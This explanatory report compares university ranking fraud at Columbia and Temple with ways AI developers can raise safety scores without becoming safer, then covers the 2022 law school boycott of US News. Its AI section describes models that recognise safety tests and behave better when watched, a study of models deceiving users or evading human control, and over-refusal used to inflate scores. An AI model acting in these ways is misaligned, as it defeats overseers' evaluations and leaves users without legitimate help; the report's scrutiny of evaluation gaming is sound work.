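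Most leading universities publish a Common Data Set, a standard form that breaks down figures such as class sizes. Columbia didn't, so Thaddeus built a spreadsheet from its online course directory, which listed the number of students in each class. Because he could not tell which graduate-level courses included undergraduates, he calculated the share of small classes twice, first assuming that undergraduates took none of these courses and then that they took nearly all of them. Neither result came close to the share Columbia had reported.

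| Measure | Columbia's figure in US News | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who work full time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | about 8 to 11 |

Every discrepancy favoured Columbia. It reported 173 part-time faculty outside medicine to US News but 1,662 to the government. At least 69 full-time faculty lacked the highest degree in their field, including Orhan Pamuk, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The measures in the table made up 13% of the ranking formula. In an April 2022 follow-up, Thaddeus argued that Columbia had also misrepresented its distance-learning courses in engineering.

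Columbia at first defended its position, as Byrne (2022) reported in *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank*, but then began a review. Its provost, Mary Boyce, announced that Columbia would send US News no data that year because it could not finish the review before the 1 July deadline. On 9 September she admitted that the university had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class sizes and faculty degrees, according to I Love the Upper West Side, a local news site. She did not say that anyone had meant to mislead US News, and Thaddeus's analysis could not establish whether anyone had.

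Within days, US News ranked Columbia 18th. The drop of 16 places is a poor measure of how much the wrong figures had raised Columbia's rank, because US News had to rank it without its usual submission. Thaddeus trusted the new rank no more than the old one. According to Fortune (2022), he called it "ridiculous" to conclude that Columbia was worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley.

Students sued Columbia, which agreed in 2025 to pay $9 million to settle the case while denying wrongdoing. Columbia had already withdrawn from the ranking, TIME reported.

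### Temple's business school

The evidence of intent is much clearer at Temple University in Philadelphia, because prosecutors had emails and witnesses. Moshe Porat was dean of its Fox School of Business from 1996 to 2018. He had set up a committee to study rankings and review the school's data, but in about 2013 he stopped using it and left the submissions to one employee, who reported to him. By 2014, Porat and two colleagues had worked out how US News calculated its rankings and were falsifying figures to suit that method, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Moshe Porat* (Chung, 2023).

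Temple University hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate its rankings data. The university's *Findings and Recommendations from Jones Day Investigation into Rankings Information* reports that the school had claimed every new student on its online MBA had submitted a score from the GMAT, a business school entrance exam, when far fewer had. An employee rounded up students' grades, for example from 3.22 to 3.30, before averaging them. The school also reported fewer offers of admission than it had made, which made it look more selective. Jones Day could not tell whether this was deliberate or a mistake. The school calculated class size by dividing the number of students by the total number of instructors and "academic coaches" assigned to the class.

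The online MBA rose from ninth place to first in 2015 and stayed there for four years. The part-time MBA rose from 53rd to seventh. The school advertised these ranks on billboards and social media, and combined enrolment in the two programmes grew from 221 to 530 in three years. The government estimated that the extra students paid nearly $40 million in tuition. Porat had replied "Good stuff" when his colleague Isaac Gottlieb told him by email that being first could add 100 to 200 students a year and that falling in the rankings could lose as many.

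US News had a chance to stop this in November 2016, when it noticed that the school claimed GMAT scores for all 198 new online students even though its website offered exemptions from the test. US News asked for an explanation, but the employee's reply didn't address the problem, and US News again ranked the programme first. Staff at the school raised concerns about the next submission in September 2017, but nobody corrected it.

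John Byrne, founder of the trade site Poets&Quants, drew attention to the figure in January 2018 with an article asking how the school could have reached 100% (Poets&Quants, 2025). Administrators who knew the figure was false warned Porat to cancel a champagne toast to the new ranking, but he went ahead. The next day they decided to tell US News, which removed the programme from the ranking two weeks later. When US News ranked the school again, it placed both programmes 41st. Enrolment in the online MBA fell from 336 to 106 within two years.

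A jury convicted Porat of conspiracy and wire fraud in November 2021. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*. The case was the first criminal prosecution over a business school ranking, according to *Moshe Porat, Former Temple Fox Dean, Sentenced To 14 Months In Prison* (Bleizeffer, 2022).

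Porat argued on appeal that students had received the education they paid for. The court disagreed, because former students had testified that they chose the school for its rank, and the jury could reasonably conclude that they had paid for a degree from a top-ranked programme and not received one. Prosecutors did not need to show that US News had lost anything, because the fraud was using a false rank to attract tuition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Supreme Court won't review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025).

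### Why US News missed it

US News relied on universities to report honestly and did not routinely audit them. Its query to Temple shows that it sometimes compared a submission with other information, but it had no procedure for making the school produce evidence before the ranking came out. A university that cheated could therefore expect a large reward and a small chance that US News would catch it.

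The people who exposed the two cases had no special access. Byrne questioned a figure that looked too good to be true, and Thaddeus used course listings and government filings that anyone could read. Both needed something to compare with the university's claim, and Thaddeus could not check faculty pay or alumni giving because he knew of no other source for them. At Temple, insiders had known about the false figures for months, but they went to US News only after a journalist started asking questions.

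After the scandal, US News asked Temple to certify its data on all its other ranked programmes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). A signed letter makes lying riskier for a university, but the university still checks its own figures. Jones Day went further in its advice to Temple, recommending that a group review every submission, that internal auditors check compliance, and that the school keep the underlying records for at least seven years.

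In its 2023 overhaul, US News dropped two disputed measures, class size and the share of faculty with the highest degree, according to Wake Forest University (2023), which had done well on several of the discarded measures. Universities can no longer raise their rank by misreporting those two figures, but they also get no credit for making their classes smaller.

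## How can an AI developer raise its score without becoming safer?

An AI developer can raise its score without becoming safer by manipulating the information it reports, the model that a rater tests, or the promises that a rater grades. Universities gamed the US News ranking mainly through the figures they reported. Several AI developers have left important details out of their safety reports, Meta entered a specially tuned model on a public leaderboard, and four developers have weakened pledges to pause development. Other methods, such as training a model to refuse almost everything, would work on some tests, but there is little evidence that developers have used them to raise their scores.

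The clearest case comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website that ranks models by how much people like their answers. Arena doesn't measure safety, but a developer could use many of the methods for raising an Arena score on a safety test. Its ranking also affects safety ratings indirectly, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used it to help choose which companies to grade in 2026.

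### Submitting a specially tuned version

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to the announcement reproduced in programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*. That version ranked second, but the standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The difference in quality was smaller than the ranks suggest, because many models had nearly the same score.

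Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Arena's "style control" setting adjusts for features such as length and formatting, but the experimental version fell only to fifth when it was switched on. The adjustment may therefore have missed much of what voters liked about those answers.

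Arena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please people, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company tries "all types of custom variants", in an article that All Global News reposted as *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed the model's uneven performance elsewhere on services that were still setting it up.

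Meta had at least disclosed that the high score belonged to an experimental version. But Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reported his remarks in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving Meta to start his own company, but he had been a senior insider when it published the work he criticised.

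Submitting a tuned version of a model is a documented tactic on a popularity leaderboard. A developer could do the same on a safety test by giving the rater a more cautious model than the one it sells. This would be much harder if the rater used the product through an ordinary customer account.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the tested one. For tests of public models, the April 2026 rules still let a developer choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The sentence allowing this is missing from a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

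### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Even without tuning a model for the test, a developer can benefit from luck by entering it several times. In March 2025, for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Arena under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising, but a developer that published only the higher score would look slightly better than it should.

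To calculate the expected gain from doing this, suppose a developer has *n* equally good versions, and each version's score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The published score's expected error is zero if the developer chooses a version before seeing any scores, but positive if it publishes the highest score.

With two versions, the expected gain is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them, and the average is unbiased, so the expected gain is half the expected gap. The difference between the scores is normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Its average size is √(2/π) times that, so the expected gap is 2σ/√π.

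For any *n*, the expected gain is σ times the integral of *n x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> over all values of *x*, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below *x*. Numerical integration gives these results:

| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard deviations | Gain in Arena points if σ is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
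| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. More votes reduce the gain, since four times as many votes halve the standard deviation.

The table goes up to 27 because Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, but they could not see the private versions' scores. They could therefore document that Meta tested many versions, but not that it chose the one with the highest score.

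Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best isn't only luck. The researchers entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so voters probably did prefer one of them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly argues that private tests help developers find their best models. This is a fair defence of a popularity ranking, but it is less relevant to safety because the version voters like best may be no safer than the others.

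The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported it as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage but about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, so LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for so many votes. The estimates differ partly because the simulation included real differences in quality, whereas LMArena was trying to isolate luck.

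Arena had first replied to the paper that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that this missed the main problem, that developers could test dozens of models and release the one with the best score. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and employed eight of the paper's thirteen authors.

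Arena's rules now label the score of any privately tested model "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes after release. These votes dilute the gain from lucky early ones. If 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones count equally, about 60% of that gain remains, and it keeps shrinking as more people vote. But Arena still lets developers test several private versions, see the results and withdraw. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, such as to three at a time, but the rules include neither measure.

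A developer can run a public safety benchmark on several versions of a model before release, so it could pick the version that scores best. This is only a possibility, but outsiders would have little chance of detecting it.

### Training on material close to the test

A model can score well on a safety test without being safer if its training data includes the test questions or very similar material, just as a student who has seen the exam questions can get a high mark without knowing the subject.

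Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but with different proportions from Arena. Raising that proportion from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Arena's.

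The experiment shows that this kind of training can work, but not that any developer has used it to raise its ranking. Some developers certainly have the data for it. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. Arena also gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve.

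Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer's training data overlaps with safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, including the top scorer, IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A developer may not know the extent of the overlap itself, because it trains on huge numbers of web pages, which often copy benchmark questions. The lack of disclosure makes high scores on published questions less convincing, though it isn't evidence of cheating. A model could learn to refuse a dangerous request in the benchmark's wording and still answer it when a user phrases it differently.

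### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request scores 100% on a test that contains only harmful requests, although it might be useless. If the rater adds an equal number of harmless requests and counts refusing those as errors, the same model scores 50%.

A model that refuses more requests may be slightly safer because it helps fewer people do harm. But it can also leave a nurse without information about overdoses, or a distressed teenager without a referral to a crisis line. A benchmark that doesn't count these harms overstates how safe the model is.

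A developer could try to improve its rating by making its model refuse too often, but this is hard to prove because a cautious developer may do the same out of fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Raters can make the tactic less useful. One of the benchmark sources in FLI's index tests for "appropriate refusals", and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores harmless requests in its Safety Index so that a model can't win by refusing everything.

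### Reporting only favourable results

Developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. A low score on such a test makes a model look safer. A developer can get a reassuring result by putting little effort into "elicitation", the evaluators' term for bringing out what a model can do. For example, it can withhold useful tools or allow the model only one attempt.

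A test's result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65). Someone trying to misuse the model could also keep trying, so a test that allows only one attempt can understate the danger.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples of tests that apparently failed to bring out a model's full abilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, but later recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman didn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had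 been too weak to show that it was safe.

He also criticised developers for not explaining their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model equalled or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in its report. OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why o3 fell short of that threshold. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cybersecurity risks but didn't publish the results. This is the closest of his examples to hiding an unfavourable result, though nobody outside Meta can tell whether the results were unfavourable.

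Stein-Perlman chose his examples because they looked bad, and he acknowledged that public information was too limited for a systematic analysis of elicitation. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a narrower but more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They used STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. Usually two of them assessed each test independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then gave the companies a chance to object.

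A comparison of reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025, found that 16 of 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Reporting on individual tests was weaker than the combined figure suggests. Gemini's report did not even partly meet more than five of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test.

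Some omissions made a model look less capable. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The o3 report illustrates how much a test's format matters. On a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation that developed the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't have chosen the easier format to avoid it. OpenAI changed another test to open-ended questions and clearly explained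 the change.

We therefore have good evidence that developers' reports are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that developers leave out results because the results look bad. Tight deadlines, carelessness and secrecy about biological risks could produce the same gaps. Some gaps persisted in 2026, when FLI's reviewers found that no company had run controlled experiments on how much its flagship model helped people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

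### Writing policies to fit a rubric

Raters that grade documents give developers an incentive to write better documents. For example, a company that copied the best provisions from its rivals' safety frameworks could score far higher on SaferAI's criteria than any of the twelve companies assessed in 2025. It could do this without hiring anyone or running any extra tests.

A company can sometimes earn credit without writing a framework of its own. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have none, but FLI reports that they gained slightly in that domain for signing other organisations' safety commitments. One reviewer called these commitments "generic", and the credit didn't lift any of the four above a D-. In the information-sharing domain, half of the ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the European Union's code of practice or answering FLI's own survey. Some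 of this cooperation produces useful information, but signing takes little effort.

Developers draft policies to fit outside definitions. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its main safety policy. The framework counts an incident as large-scale harm if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which closely follows California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. Complying with the law is not gaming, but a rater that rewards numerical thresholds would credit the company for figures that came from the legislature.

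Whistleblowing policies are a clearer case of a document that looks better than the practice. FLI's reviewers gave Meta's policy a reasonably good score but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it and for other efforts to suppress dissent. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had records inconsistent with their policies. FLI could take these differences into account because it grades a company's record separately from the text of its policy.

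This evidence shows that a grade based only on a policy's text can be misleadingly high, though it doesn't prove that any developer wrote a policy to improve its rating.

### Rewriting a commitment

Some raters judge a company partly by whether it keeps its own promises, so a company can also raise its score by making those promises easier to keep. FLI found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can check the main changes by comparing the old and new policies.

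Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when it replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The old policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and FLI's reviewers describe the new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what rivals do.

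Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The risk from AI depends on every leading developer, so a pause by one may achieve little. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

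Anthropic did add some obligations. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve a decision to go ahead if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in it.

OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other companies' models already pose. It must first judge that this won't increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and explain why its safeguards are still more protective than the other companies'. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, in an argument like Anthropic's, has suggested that one company can't slow development without help from regulators. FLI's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind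 had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid on its commitments too.

The collective action argument has some force, because a lone pause could hand the lead to a less careful company. But if every developer makes its restraint depend on the others, each can cite its rivals as a reason to continue. FLI's reviewers warn of this race to the bottom. Anthropic could also have foreseen the competition when it made its original pledge in 2023. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether such commitments were ever meant to bind one company regardless of what the others did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient", though he credited the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

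These changes don't look like gaming, because nothing suggests that they raised the companies' FLI grades. Reviewers criticised the new policies, and Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+. Meta's rose from D to D+, but the reviewers praised other parts of its new framework. Anthropic also published its new policy and gave its reasons, so "open revision" describes its change better.

The same change could still raise a score elsewhere. A rater that checks only whether a company follows its current policy would give better marks for a weaker policy the company always follows than for a strict one it sometimes breaks. The Belfer Center's researchers used developers' own frameworks to help decide which findings counted as safety hazards, so a narrower framework could reduce the number of hazards counted. The company might benefit even if it changed the policy purely because of competition.

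### Models that recognise tests

A score can also mislead even when the developer has been honest. Safety tests often look different from ordinary use. The situation may be too neat, or the opportunity to misbehave too obvious. A model that detects these signs may behave better during the test than it would with a real user.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of a rater's tests, it will misbehave in 6% of all the tests. If a newer version recognises 90%, the figure falls to 2.8%. The model appears more than twice as safe, although its behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

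In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon (2026) report results that might partly reflect this. They tested 11 models from six families in more than 1,000 scenarios that gave the models opportunities to, for example, deceive users or get round human control. The prompts never mentioned a test. The researchers assessed each model's written reasoning as well as its answer, in case a deceptive plan led to a harmless answer.

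Kumarage and colleagues detected risky behaviour in 14.45% to 72.72% of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations often did much better than older ones. They suggest that models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them, but better training could also have made the newer models safer. Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help, because it doesn't always reflect what determines the model's behaviour.

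## What happened when law schools withdrew from the US News rankings in 2022?

On 16 November 2022, Yale and Harvard law schools announced that they would stop sending data to US News. Dozens of other law schools did the same over the next few months. US News kept ranking all of them, mainly using figures that law schools have to publish anyway, but it changed its formula in ways the withdrawing schools had asked for. Most of the leading schools that withdrew still rank close to where they did before.

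### The withdrawals

Yale Law School had come first in every edition of the ranking for three decades. Its dean, Heather Gerken, argued in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* (2022) that the ranking penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers. Yale pays for fellowships that let graduates take such jobs, and she said that US News discounted these fellowships so heavily that it effectively counted the graduates as unemployed. US News also ignored loan forgiveness when measuring graduates' debt, although a forgiveness programme can wipe out a student's loans.

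Gerken also objected that test scores and college grades made up 20% of a school's rank. This pushed schools to spend scholarship money on high scorers, and by her account only Yale and Harvard still gave aid based entirely on need. She promised that Yale would publish its own data for applicants.

Harvard's dean, John Manning, made similar arguments in a letter reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Harvard Joins Yale In No Longer Participating In The U.S. News* (2022). He added that a school can lower its graduates' average debt either by giving generous aid or by admitting richer students, and applicants can't tell from the debt measure which it did. Stanford also withdrew, but its dean, Jenny Martinez, wrote in *Stanford Law School Will Not Participate in US News Law School Ranking* (2022) that a well-designed ranking could be valuable to students.

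Ten of the top 15 law schools had left within a week, and 13 had left by mid-December. Chicago, Cornell, Washington University in St. Louis, Georgia and George Mason publicly refused to join them. By 10 February 2023, TaxProf Blog had counted 42 withdrawals. The blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists 62 schools that sent no data for the 2023 edition, including Cornell, which had earlier refused to join.

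### How US News kept ranking them

The American Bar Association (ABA) requires law schools to publish figures each year on matters such as admissions and graduates' jobs. In January 2023, US News wrote to deans that it would use these figures to rank every school, whether or not the school answered its survey. Schools that answered would get more detailed profiles on its website. US News still depended on schools for their spending figures and their votes in the survey of academic reputation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TaxProf Blog reprinted along with the letter.

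US News then dropped spending from the formula and gave reputation less weight. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) lists the old and new weights, which this section combines into broader groups.

| Input | Published in 2022 | Published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Results in the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise | 3% | 25% |
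| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Entrants' test scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Spending and financial aid per student | 10% | 0% |
| Graduates' debt | 5% | 0% |
| Students per teacher and per librarian | 3% | 7% |
| Acceptance rate | 1% | 1% |

The law schools that withdrew got much of what they wanted. US News cut the weight of test scores and grades by more than half, removed the debt measure, and gave full credit for graduates who went on to further study or held long-term, full-time fellowships paid for by their school. It postponed decisions on loan forgiveness and need-based aid, saying these needed agreed definitions. The main weights were still the same in April 2026, according to Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026).

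Manning said Harvard had raised these concerns for several years before it left, so the boycott probably achieved something that complaints alone had not. But US News had its own reason to stop counting spending, since it could no longer get the figures from every school. It had also consulted more than 100 deans and law school representatives, including some from schools that stayed. Full credit for school-funded jobs could again reward schools for hiring their own unemployed graduates, although limiting the credit to long-term, full-time jobs makes this more expensive.

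### The errors of 2023

The first ranking under the new formula came out about three weeks late. US News showed schools an early version and published a preview of the top 14 on 11 April 2023, planning to release the rest a week later. Susan Svrluga reported in The Washington Post (*U.S. News delays law and med school rankings amid questions about data*) that Harvard, Berkeley and Georgetown, which had all left the rankings, then complained of apparent errors in their data, many of them about employment. Harvard told US News that it expected "accurate, publicly available numbers" even though it no longer took part.

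US News attributed the delay to an unprecedented number of inquiries, including requests to update data after its deadline. Spivey Consulting, which advises applicants and is openly hostile to the ranking, blamed US News in *U.S. News Puts Blame On Schools & Decides Transparency is Overrated* (2023). US News had used survey answers for some measures at participating schools and ABA figures for the rest. Spivey found that some schools' bar exam pass rates were off by 10%. Between the early version and the final list, 27 schools moved by at least four places, and one rose by 17. Spivey also acknowledged that some of the schools' complaints about how US News weighted jobs were wrong.

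A rater can rate a company without its cooperation but may still need the company to correct errors. US News would have had fewer problems if it had used the American Bar Association's figures for every law school.

### Where the leavers rank now

The table gives the ranks of the 13 leading schools that withdrew. The 2022 ranks come from TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard*, and the latest ranks, published in April 2026, come from its *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026).

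| Law school | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Columbia | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Harvard | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Penn | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| NYU | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Virginia | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Michigan | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Duke | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Northwestern | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| Georgetown | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| UCLA | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Their average rank was 8.0 before the boycott and 8.1 in 2026. Berkeley and Columbia fell by several places, while Virginia, Duke and Northwestern rose by about as many. Yale lost first place for the first time in 2026 and now shares second with Chicago, which never left the rankings. The new formula could account for many of these changes, so we can't use them to determine how leaving affected any one school.

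Law professor Derek Muller tried to isolate the effect of leaving on schools' peer scores in *Did "boycotting" the USNWR law rankings affect those schools' peer scores?*, a post on his blog, Excess of Democracy. The scores come from a reputation survey in which academics rate each school from 1 to 5. In 2023 the average score fell by 0.043 points at about 60 schools that had left, compared with less than 0.01 at about 130 that had not.

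The scores of schools that withdrew could have fallen without academics thinking less of them, because US News threw out the ballots of schools that sent no data, and so each of these schools lost its own staff's votes. If a school's staff made up 1% of voters and gave it a 5 while everyone else gave it a 3, losing their votes would lower its average by 0.02 points, about half the fall that Muller found.

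There seems to be no study of how the boycott affected applications or financial aid. *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It uses admissions data from 2014 to 2023 to compare yearly changes in a school's rank with changes in the test scores and grades of the class that entered the following year. If applicants follow the ranking closely, a school that rises should attract stronger students the next year. The correlations were weak throughout and often negative.

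Frye and Ryan's results suggest that a school that withdrew could lose a few places without losing many good students. Their conclusion that applicants have stopped caring about the ranking goes too far. A move from 40th to 38th gives applicants little reason to change their plans, but the same applicants might still care whether a school is 10th or 60th. Frye and Ryan's earlier work found that the schools with the strongest students were generally those US News ranked highly.

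### Principle or self-interest?

Yale had already adopted policies that hurt its score. It gave no scholarships for high test scores, had just made tuition free for students from families below the poverty line, and paid for the fellowships that US News discounted. Bill Henderson, a law professor writing for Legal Evolution (2022), saw these policies as a move towards "unilateral disarmament" in the competition for rank. The policies support Gerken's claim that she withdrew the school on principle.

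Henderson also explained why leaving suited Yale. US News scored each input by how many standard deviations a school was from the average. Most inputs had a ceiling, such as the top test score, but spending had none, so a very rich school could pull far ahead. In the mid-2000s, Yale's spending score was 5.9, almost two points above the next school's. By 2022 it was 4.3, and the lead had shrunk to almost one point. Spending counted for 9% of the total score, so the advantage it gave Yale there had fallen from about 0.18 to 0.09 points. Gerken risked being dean when Yale fell to second place.

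Less neutral sources also offer evidence of self-interest. *Before Pulling Out of Rankings, Yale Law School Took a Hit*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, pointed out that Yale's reputation score had slipped below its competitors'. *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott*, in Tipping the Scales, reported that US News had accused leading schools of avoiding accountability and suggested that some deans wanted to rely less on test scores before the Supreme Court ruled on affirmative action. US News had an obvious interest in making the schools that withdrew look bad.

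Yale had reasons of both principle and self-interest to leave, and both probably played a part. Fear of losing first place can't explain why Berkeley or Georgetown left, and neither had Yale's money. But they left after Yale and Harvard, when leaving was much less likely to embarrass a school. Yale's drop in the rankings in 2026 doesn't settle why it left either, because by then the formula no longer rewarded spending.

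### Why silence is supposed to look bad

Economic theory suggests that refusing to provide information will hurt those who refuse. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises work from 1981 in which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove any true claim will reveal everything, because buyers are suspicious of silence. Economists call this "unravelling".

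Suppose many firms have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its score and can prove it for free, but can't lie about it. If every firm is silent, buyers assume each one is average and guess 50. Any firm above 50 then gains by publishing its score. The firms that remain silent are all between 0 and 50, so buyers lower their guess to 25, and firms above 25 now gain by publishing too. The guess falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and after two more rounds it is below 2. In the end, buyers assume a silent firm has the worst possible score, and only a firm with that score is willing to stay silent.

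This depends on strong assumptions, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes two ways it can fail. The first is that disclosure costs something. If publishing costs a firm the equivalent of 10 points, firms below 20 will stay silent and buyers will guess that they score 10. A firm at exactly 20 gets 10 whether it publishes (20 − 10) or stays silent. With scores spread like this, the cutoff is twice the cost until the cost reaches 50, when no firm gains by publishing.

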